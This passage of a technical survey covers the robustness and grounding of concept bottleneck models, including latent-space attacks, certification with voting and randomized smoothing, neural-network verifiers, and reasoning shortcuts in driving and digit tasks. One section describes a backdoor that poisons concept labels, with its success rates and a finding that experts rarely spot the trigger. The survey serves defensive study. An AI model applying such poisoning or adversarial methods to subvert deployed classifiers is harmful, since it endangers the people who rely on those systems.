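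The second half of that conclusion needs care, because the attacked concepts belong to the generator, not the classifier. The attack changes what the picture shows, so both classifiers receive a picture of a slightly different bird. A model that relies on wing colour should react when the wing colour changes, so some of the extra sensitivity may be appropriate. These are also decision attacks, since the measure is whether the final answer changes. Zhang and colleagues never tried to change a bottleneck model's predicted concepts while keeping its answer the same. They describe the test as a practical stress test, not a head-to-head comparison.

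The bottleneck model's advantage against latent attacks did not extend to random noise. Adding random noise to the latent vector changed its answers on birds slightly more often than the ordinary classifier's at every strength, for example 31.4% against 27.1% at the lowest. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

### Similar classes and more concepts

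The benefit of a bottleneck also depends on the task. RIVAL-10 was so easy that noise in the latent vector almost never changed either model's answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore added ten classes that resemble the original ones. With a ResNet-50 as the image network, moderate noise then changed 8.0% of the ordinary classifier's answers and 6.1% of the bottleneck model's. When they added ten dissimilar classes instead, both rates stayed below 1%. They conclude that bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar, if developers choose the concepts carefully.

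Their other results weaken this conclusion. With a different image network, DenseNet-161, the order reversed, and the same noise changed 6.7% of the ordinary classifier's answers and 10.0% of the bottleneck model's. The bottleneck model was also slightly worse under random noise on the bird species, which are similar to one another too. Class similarity clearly makes every model's answers less stable, but the experiments do not establish that it favours the bottleneck.

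The number of concepts had small and inconsistent effects. Zhang and colleagues extended the 18 RIVAL-10 concepts to 27 and then 36, and flipped ten of them in the generator each time. With 27 concepts, the bottleneck model changed 9.29% of its answers and the ordinary classifier 9.42%. With 36, the figures were 3.11% and 2.65%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some added concepts are redundant, so flipping them does no harm, while others are correlated and spread the disturbance.

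All of this evidence comes from generated pictures, and real photographs may give different results. Zhang et al. also tested only post-hoc bottleneck models, which add a concept layer to a trained network with frozen parameters. Sinha et al. and Rasheed et al. trained $g$ on concept labels and attacked pixels. The reconciliation is convincing about what each study measured, but none of the three studies ran both kinds of pixel attack on the same models.

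### Backdoors in the training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. This is a *backdoor attack*, and it doesn't require calculating a new change for each image. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the problem.

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, put the trigger in the concepts. In a small share of the training examples, they overwrote some of the concept labels with a fixed pattern and changed the class label to the target class, leaving the images unchanged. On the birds, the trigger used 20 of 116 concepts. When they altered 2% of the examples, the stronger version of the attack made the model name the target species for 77.7% of test birds from other species, while accuracy without the trigger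 fell only from 80.7% to 80.3%. Altering 10% raised the success rate to 93.0% and lowered accuracy to 75.5%. On a dataset of animals, the same version succeeded 25.3% of the time at 2% and 65.3% at 10%.

These figures overstate what an attacker could do in practice, because Lai and colleagues inserted the trigger directly into the predicted concepts during testing. They acknowledge that a real attacker would have to alter the image so that $g$ predicted the trigger, and they assume a tool for this exists. The experiments show that $f$ can learn a backdoor, but they don't measure how often an attacker could activate it with an image.

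People may not notice such a trigger. Lai and colleagues showed three computer vision experts the concept values of 30 altered and 30 clean examples and asked them to pick out the altered ones. The experts' F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, were 0.67, 0.34 and 0.06. Even the best expert did no better than someone who called all 60 examples altered, which would also score 0.67.

This counts against what Baniecki and Biecek (2025) expected in *Birds look like cars*, that backdoors would be much easier to discover in concept bottleneck models because a person can compare the named concepts with the image. They did not test this. They planted backdoors in a different kind of interpretable model, which explains its answers by pointing to typical image patches, and made the explanations hide the trigger. Comparing 116 concepts with every image is also a lot of work.

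A proof about the decision layer could be more useful here, because this backdoor works through $f$. Engineers could use a verifier to check whether $f$ ever predicts a species when most of that species' usual attributes are absent, and the trigger pattern might turn up as a counterexample. But a decision layer without a backdoor can also give odd predictions for combinations of attributes that no bird has, so engineers would have to separate real backdoors from harmless counterexamples.

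Another option is to limit how much a trigger can affect. *Guarding the Gate* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) divides the concepts into groups with similar names, trains a separate classifier on each group and lets the classifiers vote. A trigger that touches two concepts can corrupt at most two votes. If seven classifiers vote six to one for the right species, two corrupted votes still leave a majority of four to three, while a third could reverse the result. The paper turns this idea into a guarantee for triggers up to a certain size. The vote count alone does not cover the false class labels, because every group's classifier trains on the same altered examples and they can mislead even classifiers whose concepts the attacker never touched.

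## Proving robustness through the concept predictor

A vote among groups of concepts can still give the right answer when a few groups are corrupted. A decision layer can tolerate wrong concepts in a similar way, without extra classifiers, if its classes differ from one another in enough concepts. If two traffic signs differ in three concepts and the concept predictor $g$ gets one concept wrong, the other two still match the right sign. Engineers might then be able to prove that an attack can't change the decision without proving that $g$ keeps every concept unchanged.

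### Pooling nearby combinations

Chen and Zhao built this idea into a bottleneck model. Their starting point is the Neural Probabilistic Circuit (NPC), in which each concept is an attribute with several possible values, such as colour or shape. The concept predictor gives a probability to every value of every attribute. A probabilistic circuit, trained separately, supplies the probability of each class $y$ for each combination $a$ of attribute values. With $K$ attributes, the model computes

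$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} \Big[\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(a_k \mid x)\Big]\, P(y \mid a).$$

The product in brackets is the weight that $g$ puts on a combination. Suppose that, for an image of a no-entry sign, $g$ gives "circle" and "slash" probability 1 and "red" probability 0.9. The combination (red, circle, slash) then has weight 0.9. An attack that raises the probability of "blue" to 0.9 moves this weight to (blue, circle, slash). No real sign has that combination, so the circuit may give "no entry" almost none of the weight, and another class can score highest.

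The robust variant, RNPC, uses the same trained parts and changes only how it combines them. For each class it lists the combinations that are common in the data, which are the class's *codes*. The Hamming distance between two combinations is the number of attributes in which they differ, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between codes of different classes. The tolerance radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d_{\min} - 1}{2} \right\rfloor.$$

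RNPC then defines a neighbourhood for each class, containing its codes and every uncommon combination within distance $r$ of one of them. Since $2r$ is less than $d_{\min}$, no combination belongs to two neighbourhoods. The model counts all the weight in each neighbourhood as evidence for that class, which Chen and Zhao call class-wise integration. If $r$ is at least 1, (blue, circle, slash) lies in the neighbourhood of "no entry", so the attack on the colour moves weight within that neighbourhood and barely affects the result.

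### What the theorems guarantee

Chen and Zhao's limit for NPC is the sum of the largest changes in the attribute probabilities. It measures change by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and lies between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent. The model multiplies the attribute probabilities whether or not they are independent, so the limit holds for the numbers it computes, but the assumption affects whether those numbers match reality.

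For RNPC, the limit is the largest relative change in the weight of any neighbourhood. To compare the two models, Chen and Zhao also assume that $g$ is *differentially private*. This means that $g$ is randomised and that, for any two images within the attacker's reach, the probability of any output differs by at most a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. RNPC's limit is then at most

$$\alpha = e^{K\epsilon} - 1,$$

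while NPC's is at most $\alpha$ times half the number of possible combinations. With five digits as attributes, that factor is 50,000.

This comparison is between two upper bounds, and a smaller bound doesn't prove that the actual change is smaller. The bounds can also be too large to rule anything out. Chen and Zhao tested the private version with $\epsilon = 0.5$, which makes $\alpha$ about 3.5 for three attributes and 11.2 for five. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so neither theorem constrains these models. With five attributes, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.14 for RNPC's bound to fall below 1. RNPC did resist attacks much better than NPC on the digit tasks in this test, but that is experimental evidence and doesn't follow from the theorems.

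A perfect guarantee can also be worthless. With a radius of 5 in the five-digit task, every neighbourhood covers all the combinations, so the image no longer influences the answer and the limit on the change is exactly 0. Accuracy at this radius was 29.9% with and without an attack.

### Attack results

RNPC needs classes that are far apart, and ordinary datasets often don't have them. The full German traffic-sign dataset, with four attributes, has $d_{\min} = 1$ and therefore $r = 0$. Chen and Zhao constructed four tasks with larger distances:

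| Task | Attributes | $d_{\min}$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of five digits | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Synthetic faces | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Traffic signs in four groups | 4 | 3 | 1 |

These distances depend on leaving most combinations out. In the three-digit task, only 10 of the 1,000 possible triples occur, and any two of them differ in all three digits. The traffic-sign task puts eight speed limits, from 20 to 120, into a single class. A car needs to tell those signs apart, but with these attributes the distance between some of them is only 1.

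All the models were more than 98% accurate on unaltered images. Chen and Zhao then altered each image to make $g$ misread one attribute, changing each pixel by at most 0.11 of the brightness range, or 28 steps out of 255. On the digit tasks, $g$ got the attacked attribute wrong almost every time. On the five-digit task, NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. RNPC's lead over the best other model reached 45% on three digits with one attacked, and 37% on five digits with two attacked. The lead tended to shrink once the number of attacked digits exceeded $r$.

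RNPC was no better than NPC on the synthetic faces, because both were already very robust. The two were also similar on the traffic signs, where their advantage over other bottleneck models disappeared as the attack grew stronger.

These attacks targeted the attributes. An attacker who targeted the final class could search for attribute errors that lead to another class's neighbourhood, so the accuracies may overstate how well RNPC would do against the worst-case attack.

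### What the tolerance radius saves

For hard concepts, the idea gives a simple rule for what engineers have to prove. Suppose there are $k$ yes-or-no concepts, each class has one code, and the decision layer $f$ outputs the class whose code is nearest to the predicted concepts $c$. This $f$ is an ordinary linear layer, because the Hamming distance from $c$ to a code $v$ equals $\sum_i v_i + \sum_i (1 - 2v_i)\,c_i$.

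Suppose also that the predicted concepts for an image $x$ are exactly the code of class $y$. If an attack changes $m \le r$ of them, the new vector is at distance $m$ from that code and at least $d_{\min} - m \ge r + 1$ from every other, because $d_{\min} \ge 2r + 1$. So $f$ still predicts $y$. Certificates for any $k - r$ concepts at $x$ therefore certify the decision, even if the attacker changes the other $r$. If $g$ gets $s$ concepts wrong on the unaltered image, engineers can leave only $r - s$ concepts uncertified.

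Take three road signs and five concepts:

| Concept | No entry | Ahead only | Give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White bar | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrow | 0 | 1 | 0 |

"No entry" differs from each of the other signs in three concepts, and the other two differ from each other in four. This gives $d_{\min} = 3$ and $r = 1$, so certifying four of the five concepts is enough. If an attacker erases the white bar from a no-entry sign, the vector is at distance 1 from "no entry" and 2 from each of the others. If the attacker also erases "red", the nearest code becomes "ahead only".

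The radius describes the worst case, and a particular image may tolerate more wrong concepts. The layer ranks class $y$ above class $t$ as long as fewer than half of the concepts that distinguish them have changed. "No entry" and "ahead only" differ in red, white bar and arrow, while "no entry" and "give way" differ in circle, triangle and white bar. Both "red" and "circle" can therefore be wrong, because only one of the three concepts in each comparison has changed. For "no entry", certificates for "triangle", "white bar" and "arrow" are enough.

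When there are many concepts, tolerating a few failures can greatly increase the share of images with a proof. If each of the 312 concepts passes independently on 99% of images, requiring all of them to pass leaves only about 4% of images with a proof. If the decision layer tolerates five failures, which requires $d_{\min} = 11$, the share rises to about 90%.

The tolerance radius reduces the number of proofs that have to succeed, but not the size of $g$. A verifier still has to carry its bounds through all the layers that the concepts share, even if it ignores a few outputs.

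It also doesn't help with many safety rules. The driving model outputs "go" at (0, 0, 0) and "brake" at (1, 0, 0), which are at distance 1, so $r = 0$. The same holds for any rule where changing one concept can change the output, and for adding digits if every combination of digits can occur.

Chen and Zhao suggest increasing the distance by adding attributes that help distinguish the classes, which requires more labelling, or by repeating existing attributes. If two classes differ only in colour, counting colour three times raises $d_{\min}$ from 1 to 3 and $r$ from 0 to 1. But if all three copies come from the same colour predictor, one misread colour makes all three wrong, so the repetition adds no robustness. Three separately trained colour predictors would help to the extent that they fail on different images.

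### Errors that occur together

The repeated colour is an extreme case of a general problem. In most bottleneck models, one network computes all the concepts and only its last layer has separate weights for each, so a disturbance in the shared layers can change many concepts at once.

In the road-sign example, a single mistake can exceed the tolerance. If $g$ mistakes the circle on "no entry" for a triangle, "circle" drops to 0 and "triangle" rises to 1, which makes "give way" the nearest code. Using attributes with several values counts this mistake as one error instead of two. The three signs become (red, circle, bar), (blue, circle, arrow) and (red, triangle, none). "No entry" now differs from each of the others in only two attributes, so $d_{\min} = 2$ and $r = 0$.

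Errors can spread between attributes even without a shared network. Chen and Zhao used a separate two-layer network for each attribute of the traffic signs, yet attacking any one attribute greatly reduced accuracy on others. They think this happened because the networks learned features that occur together. In their data, a diamond shape always came with the colour white, so a network might recognise "white" partly by the diamond. When they trained the networks on images with attacks on randomly chosen attributes, errors spread much less, and both NPC and RNPC became more robust than the other bottleneck models.

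If a verifier has certified $k - r$ concepts, the decision is safe however the remaining errors are correlated. Correlation does affect how often the tolerance helps. If the failures among the 312 concepts all fell on the same 1% of images, a tolerance of five would help with almost none of those images, and the other 99% wouldn't need it.

Even when the decision does not change, the model still outputs the wrong concepts, which is the weakness that concept attacks exploit. It could output the nearest code instead of its own predictions, but that would give a person no information beyond the class name.

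### Verifying the network and the rules together

The decision is robust if no single image in the region changes too many concepts at once, even if different images change different ones. Certifying a fixed set of concepts proves more than this. A verifier can check the weaker condition only by analyzing $g$ and $f$ together.

Manginas and colleagues took this approach in their driving experiment, where one network detects red lights and cars in front and another chooses between braking and accelerating. Besides the braking rule, they required the car to do exactly one of the two actions. Their method has three steps:

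1. A compiler rewrites the rules as a circuit of "and", "or" and "not", arranged so that no case counts twice.
2. Multiplication replaces "and", addition replaces "or", and $1 - p$ replaces "not". The result is an arithmetic circuit that computes the probability that the rules hold.
3. The engineers attach this circuit to the outputs of the networks and save the whole as a single network in a standard file format, which existing verifiers can read.

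For the driving rules, the circuit computes

$$p = p_{\text{brake}} + p_{\text{accelerate}}\,(1 - p_{\text{red}})(1 - p_{\text{car}}).$$

With probabilities of 0.7 for braking, 0.3 for accelerating, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car, $p$ is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.724$. The proof succeeds if the verifier's lower bound on $p$ is above 0.5.

An exact answer would take a great deal of computation. When the other network outputs are fixed, $p$ is linear in each output, so its extreme values lie at the ends of the outputs' ranges, and the verifier may have to try all $2^n$ combinations of upper and lower limits for the $n$ outputs. If nobody has compiled the rules, evaluating even one combination means summing over every case in which the rules hold, which is a hard counting problem. Manginas and colleagues prove that the combined problem is NP$^{\#\text{P}}$-hard, meaning at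 least as hard as any problem that a search could solve with instant answers to counting problems. Compiling the rules in advance means the counting work is done only once, but the search for each image is still NP-hard.

They avoid the search by using interval bound propagation through the circuit as well as the networks. The small loss on sums of five handwritten digits, with $\varepsilon = 0.001$, was smaller still on shorter sums:

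| Digits in the sum | Proved, exact circuit | Proved, approximate circuit | Expected if each digit had to pass separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.3% | 81.2% | 82.1% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 76.7% | 78.1% |

The last column extrapolates the two-digit result, which corresponds to a 95.2% chance for each digit, to longer sums, and it closely matches the exact results. A joint proof of an addition can't require much less of $g$ than separate proofs for the digits, because one misread digit always changes the sum.

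The approximate method is also fast. Marabou, an exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone, which Manginas and colleagues describe as several orders of magnitude slower than their method on the whole system. In the driving experiment, each image had 240 by 320 pixels in three colours, or 230,400 numbers, and each check took about 0.09 seconds at every $\varepsilon$. The networks were accurate on ordinary images (97.2% for detecting objects and 96.3% for choosing the action). The proof failed on every image at $\varepsilon = 0.001$ because the limits had become too loose, not because the method was slow or the networks were inaccurate.

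Joining the parts also doesn't automatically recover what a split proof loses. In the video of the van that hides a traffic light, the "red light" score falls as the "car in front" score rises, and their sum is always 1.2. Interval bound propagation gives the circuit a separate range for each score, so it must allow for both being 0.3 at once, just as the split proof did. A method that tracks linear relations between outputs would capture the constant sum. Manginas and colleagues leave such methods to future work, together with training the networks so that their bounds stay tight, which they expect to allow proofs for much larger changes.

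The driving property is also weaker than it sounds. Since $p$ is never less than $p_{\text{brake}}$, a network that always brakes satisfies the property on every image, even if the other network never detects a red light.

### Certificates from random noise

*Randomized smoothing* avoids loose bounds by never looking inside the network. It replaces a classifier with a vote. The classifier runs on many noisy copies of the input, and the most common answer wins. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the top answer and the runner-up have probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the vote can't change for any shift of the input shorter than

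$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma = 0.3$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $R$ is about 0.38. The probabilities come from sampling, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence, usually below 100%.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to their comparison of an ordinary classifier with a bottleneck model on generated pictures. One certificate adds Gaussian noise to the latent vector, the list of random numbers behind each picture. The other flips each of the generator's concepts with probability $\rho$ and certifies a number of flips. They took 1,000 noisy samples per picture and set the confidence at 95%. For the bird pictures, the results were:

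| Noise | Ordinary classifier: answer kept | Ordinary classifier: average radius | Bottleneck model: answer kept | Bottleneck model: average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent, $\sigma = 0.01$ | 96.2% | 0.023 | 97.4% | 0.022 |
| Latent, $\sigma = 0.10$ | 81.7% | 0.103 | 77.2% | 0.092 |
| Latent, $\sigma = 0.30$ | 62.4% | 0.126 | 57.1% | 0.118 |
| Concepts, $\rho = 0.10$ | 95.1% | 0.002 flips | 95.8% | 0.001 flips |

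"Answer kept" is the share of pictures for which the vote agrees with the original answer. The bottleneck model had smaller certified radii at every level of latent noise, although it withstood strong latent attacks better, so certification and attack tests can rank the same models differently.

For birds, the average radius of the concept certificates never exceeded 0.009 flips at any noise level, so for more than 99% of the pictures with a correct vote, the certificate didn't cover even one changed concept. On the ten easily distinguished classes of RIVAL-10, the average was about 1.8 flips out of 18 concepts at $\rho = 0.10$ and about 3 at $\rho = 0.20$, with almost no difference between the two models.

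These numbers apply to the vote, not to the classifier that produces it. They cover changes to the generator's latent vector or concepts, so they don't bound changes to pixels, and they apply only to pictures that this generator can draw. Flipping a concept here changes what the picture shows, whereas the tolerance radius concerns cases where the picture stays nearly the same and $g$ misreports it.

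Adding the noise to the pixels would give the certificates that the tolerance radius needs. A vote over noisy copies of the photograph would decide each hard concept, and the same copies would serve all the concepts. Engineers would have to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the 312 concepts, but this would reduce the certified radius only modestly, from about $2.75\sigma$ for one concept to $2.38\sigma$ for each of 312 if all 1,000 votes on a concept agree. It is harder to know whether $g$ would still recognise wing colours under heavy noise. Zhang and colleagues didn't test pixel noise, and they say that their analysis doesn't replace standard tests of attacks on pixels.

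### How large a network verifiers can handle

Proofs that don't rely on sampling have to analyze the network itself. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven verification tools, and Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 a year later. α,β-CROWN won both times, using a single graphics processor. The 2026 runner-up, vibecheck, was a new tool that its developers had built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

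The sizes of the 2026 networks depend heavily on how much of the input may vary:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Numbers that may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Generated pictures of a car ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |

The networks in the first two rows are the closest to a concept predictor. The larger network in the first row has almost the same layout as a ResNet-18, the image network in many bottleneck models, but about a third of its parameters. A ResNet-18 for bird photographs also takes 224 by 224 colour pixels, 49 times as many inputs. The benchmark's developers trained these networks with a verification method in the loop, which makes proofs easier, and most published concept predictors weren't trained this way. Both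 rows are reused from the 2022 competition, with some networks dropped, so they show what tools can do on these networks, not the largest network the tools could handle.

Verification of transformers is further behind. The two transformers in the competition have two or three layers because their developers shrank them to make verification feasible. They correctly sort about 60% of small photographs into ten classes. Chen and Zhao suggest obtaining concepts from large vision-language models when a dataset has no concept labels, but $g$ would then be a far larger transformer.

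Zheng and colleagues judge that existing tools can verify networks of the size that physical systems use for control and perception. For foundation models, they advise verifying the interfaces and the reasoning around the model instead of the model itself. The competition's standard format for properties now allows several networks in one property, which makes joint proofs easier. A proof about a driving network and a separate red-light detector would need this feature.

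### A robust concept can still be wrong

Even a perfect verifier of local robustness would not show that the concept predictor is correct, because local robustness only requires the output to stay the same under small changes to the input. If $g$ misses the red light in a photograph, a certificate for that photograph proves that $g$ also misses the light in every image within $\varepsilon$ of it. A predictor that always reports "no red light" is locally robust everywhere, at any $\varepsilon$.

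The rule about the tolerance radius has the same gap. It assumes that the predicted concepts for the unaltered image match, or nearly match, the code of the right class, and no certificate can establish this. Engineers can check it on photographs that people have labelled, but photographs taken on the road have no labels, so there the proof shows only that a small attack wouldn't change the answer. Zhang and colleagues' smoothing results have a similar limit, since they measure whether the vote agrees with both models' original answer, not with the true species.

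Larger regions don't solve the problem. If $\varepsilon$ is big enough to cover many different red-light photographs, the region also contains images in which the light has disappeared, and a correct predictor must change its answer for those images.

The competition's test with generated car pictures comes closer to proving correctness. One network draws a road with a car at a requested distance, using four further numbers to vary the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. Verifiers try to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance throughout a small range of all five numbers. This property concerns what the picture shows, and because only five numbers vary, verifiers can attempt to prove it for networks with up to 68 million parameters. But if the first network draws the car at the wrong distance and the second has learned the same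 mistake, the property holds although both are wrong.

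## Whether predicted concepts mean what their labels say

Robustness proofs don't depend on the names of the concepts. A developer names one output of the concept predictor $g$ "red light", but training determines what that output responds to. *Grounding* is the match between the name and what the output responds to, so "red light" is well grounded if red lights are what trigger that output.

Unless the concepts are well grounded, neither a proof about the decision layer $f$ nor a specification that takes its concepts from a concept map establishes anything about the road. The training data may not determine which name belongs to which thing. Even if they do, $g$ may detect the thing by some other feature that usually occurs with it.

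### When training labels leave the meaning open

Suppose the developers of the driving model fix the rule "brake if any of the three concepts is 1" and train $g$ only on frames labeled "brake" or "go", with no labels for red lights, cars or pedestrians. They expect $g$ to learn the concepts anyway, because it can produce the right action only by passing concepts through the rule. Developers who combine a network with logical rules often train this way because concept labels are expensive.

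Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a *reasoning shortcut* as a concept predictor that fits the training labels as well as any predictor could but whose concepts differ from the true ones. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* expresses this with a map $\alpha$. For each vector $c$ of true concepts, $\alpha(c)$ is the vector that $g$ reports for scenes of that kind. The map is a shortcut if

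$$f(\alpha(c)) = f(c)\ \text{ for every } c \text{ in the training data, but } \alpha(c) \neq c \text{ for at least one } c.$$

More training doesn't remove a shortcut, because its score is already as good as possible.

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, count the maps that fit the labels. Let $S_y$ be the set of concept vectors for which the rule gives output $y$. If the training data cover every combination of concepts, $\alpha$ can send each vector in $S_y$ to any member of $S_y$ without causing an error, so the number of maps that fit is

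$$\prod_y |S_y|^{|S_y|}.$$

The braking rule gives "go" for one concept vector and "brake" for seven, so $1^1 \times 7^7 = 823{,}543$ maps fit the rule, and only one of them is correct. The outputs determine what the concepts mean only if each output comes from a single vector. For example, with two concepts and the rule $y = 2c_1 + c_2$, the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 each come from one vector, so only the correct map fits.

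The count overstates the danger because it allows $\alpha$ to treat every combination separately. A network that correctly reports a red light on an empty road will probably also report it when a pedestrian is there. But more than one simple, systematic map still fits the braking labels.

### Swapping "red light" and "pedestrian"

In one of the shortcuts, the predictor outputs "pedestrian" when there is a red light and "red light" when there is a pedestrian. If $\sigma$ denotes this swap, then $f(\sigma(c)) = f(c)$ for every $c$, because the rule treats all its concepts alike. The swapped model therefore takes the same action as a correct one on every possible image, and neither testing nor attacking the car's braking can distinguish the two.

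As with Barbiero's rule, every proof about the decision layer still holds after the swap. The robustness certificates also remain valid. If a verifier proves that a correct predictor $g$ satisfies $g(x') = g(x)$ for every image $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, then $\sigma(g(x')) = \sigma(g(x))$. The swapped predictor therefore has the same certificates, with two names exchanged.

The swap matters once someone reuses the concepts under a rule that treats them differently. The standard example is an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, so it brakes only for a car in front or a pedestrian:

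| On the road | The swapped model reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance | Ambulance should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Goes | Goes | Go |
| Car in front | Car in front | Brakes | Brakes | Brake |
| Red light | Pedestrian | Brakes | Brakes | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Brakes | Goes | Brake |
| Red light and pedestrian | Both | Brakes | Brakes | Brake |

The ambulance stops at red lights but not for pedestrians. An engineer who checks the new rule beforehand can correctly prove that the ambulance brakes whenever "pedestrian" is 1, but this proof doesn't reveal the problem. After a collision, the log shows "red light" and no pedestrian, so an investigator would suspect a missed detection even though $g$ did react to the person.

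A few photographs with concept labels would expose a complete swap of two concepts, because the model gets both wrong whenever only one is present. Partial confusions are harder to find. For example, a model that predicts "red light" for red lights and also for pedestrians is right about red lights in every frame without a pedestrian.

### Whether models learn shortcuts

Marconato, Vergari and their co-authors trained three kinds of rule-based model on two small tasks, computing the parity of three bits and adding two handwritten digits, with data that covered every combination of concepts. They kept training until they had 30 models of each kind that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All of the parity models learned a shortcut, as did 83% to 100% of the addition models. A network that sees both digits at once can misread them and still get the sum right.

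Making each concept depend only on its own part of the input, for instance by applying one network to each digit separately, stopped all of the models from learning a shortcut. But this protection failed when the training data left out some combinations. One version of digit addition used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones, so a model could swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get all the sums right. Without further measures, the F1 score was between 85% and 99% for the sums but at most 0.3% for the digits.

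The driving frames of BDD-OIA gave a less extreme result. Marconato and colleagues used a model whose actions always obey the traffic rules, and trained it with and without labels for the 21 concepts:

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels only | 71.4% | 39.4% |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2% | 60.5% |
| Concept labels only | 64.8% | 60.3% |

The model trained without concept labels was the best at choosing actions but the worst at predicting concepts. For some actions, it predicted the same concept vector regardless of which concepts were present. Training with concept labels improved the concept predictions a lot, but an F1 score of about 60% is still poor. Part of the reason is that annotators had often marked the concepts needed for "turn left" as absent when they were present.

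In most concept bottleneck models, the decision layer is learned too, so the labels constrain the concepts even less. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* calls the result a *joint* reasoning shortcut, in which wrong concepts and a wrong rule cancel out. Its example is a model that decides whether the sum of two digits is odd, but never sees an even digit followed by an odd one in training. The model can learn concepts and a rule that together give the right answer for every training pair, yet output −1 when an even digit is followed by an odd one. The usual remedy is to label the concepts, which Koh and colleagues did from the start, so the risk is greatest for models that learn from few or no concept labels.

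### Removing the ambiguity

Developers can sometimes make concepts match their labels by using better training data. Suppose a single network reads each digit separately and learns from two sums, $4+5=9$ and $3+2=5$. It can read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding $5+5=10$ forces it to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding $5+3=8$ then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

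More frames can't do this for the braking rule, which allows the swap even with complete data, but a second rule can. The ordinary car brakes and an ambulance goes only when the scene contains just a red light. If the developers also train the model on ambulance journeys, this difference fixes the concepts the model predicts for that scene and makes the swap impossible. The other six braking combinations still lead to "brake" under both rules, so $6^6 = 46{,}656$ maps remain, including the one that confuses cars with pedestrians.

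Concept labels settle the matter directly. If the developers label the concepts for $m$ of the seven braking combinations, the number of maps falls to $7^{7-m}$. They can also train the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which works only if it reports a different vector for each combination. This leaves $(7-m)!$ maps:

| Braking combinations with concept labels | Maps that fit | Maps that fit and allow reconstruction |
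|---|---|---|
| 0 | 823,543 | 5,040 |
| 3 | 2,401 | 24 |
| 6 | 7 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |

Reconstruction alone doesn't rule out a model that swaps "red light" and "pedestrian", since the two still get different predictions. Labels for nearly every combination of concepts do rule it out, but the number of combinations doubles with each added concept.

Processing each object separately would take less work if it were possible. Suppose each predicted concept could depend only on the corresponding true concept. The labels "brake" and "go" would then fix the meanings of all three concepts, because a clear road forces each concept to be 0 when its object is absent, and a scene with a single hazard forces that hazard's concept to be 1. For digits, developers can separate the objects by cropping the image in half. For road scenes, they first need something that finds the traffic lights and the people.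 *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* notes that people have rarely drawn the necessary boxes around objects and that automatic detectors make mistakes. A detector's own concept of a traffic light would also need grounding.

Engineers can check for this ambiguity before training. The tool countrss turns the question into a logical formula and estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. A procedure by Takemura and colleagues (2026) can prove that a set of constraints leaves only the intended meaning. These formal results about grounding concern the task, not the trained network. The theorem behind them assumes, among other things, that the model fits the label distribution perfectly and that the image determines the true concepts.

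For models that fit imperfectly, a weaker guarantee holds in some cases. If one network processes each of $k$ inputs separately, and the rule gives a different output for each value when all $k$ inputs have the same value, then the concept error is at most on the order of the $k$-th root of the label error. With two digits and 1% of sums wrong, the bound is 10% times an unknown constant.

Without concept labels, a developer can also train several predictors and compare them. If the task allows many shortcuts, the predictors are likely to learn different ones and disagree about the affected concepts. The BEARS method trains 5 to 10 predictors to be as different as possible, so their disagreement shows up as uncertainty about "red light" and "pedestrian" but not "green light". Agreement doesn't prove that the concepts are right, because all the predictors could have learned the same shortcut.

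### Where the predictor looks

Even complete and correct concept labels determine only what $g$ outputs on the training images, not which pixels it uses. If every red light in those images has a queue of waiting cars in front of it, $g$ can learn to predict "red light" from the queue, and it will then miss a red light at an empty junction.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested whether concept predictions depend on the part of the image where the concept lies. They began with synthetic images containing one to eight shapes in fixed positions, each a triangle or a square. The concepts were "is a triangle" and "is a square" for each position. The shapes were independent of each other. The networks reached perfect accuracy on concepts and outputs.

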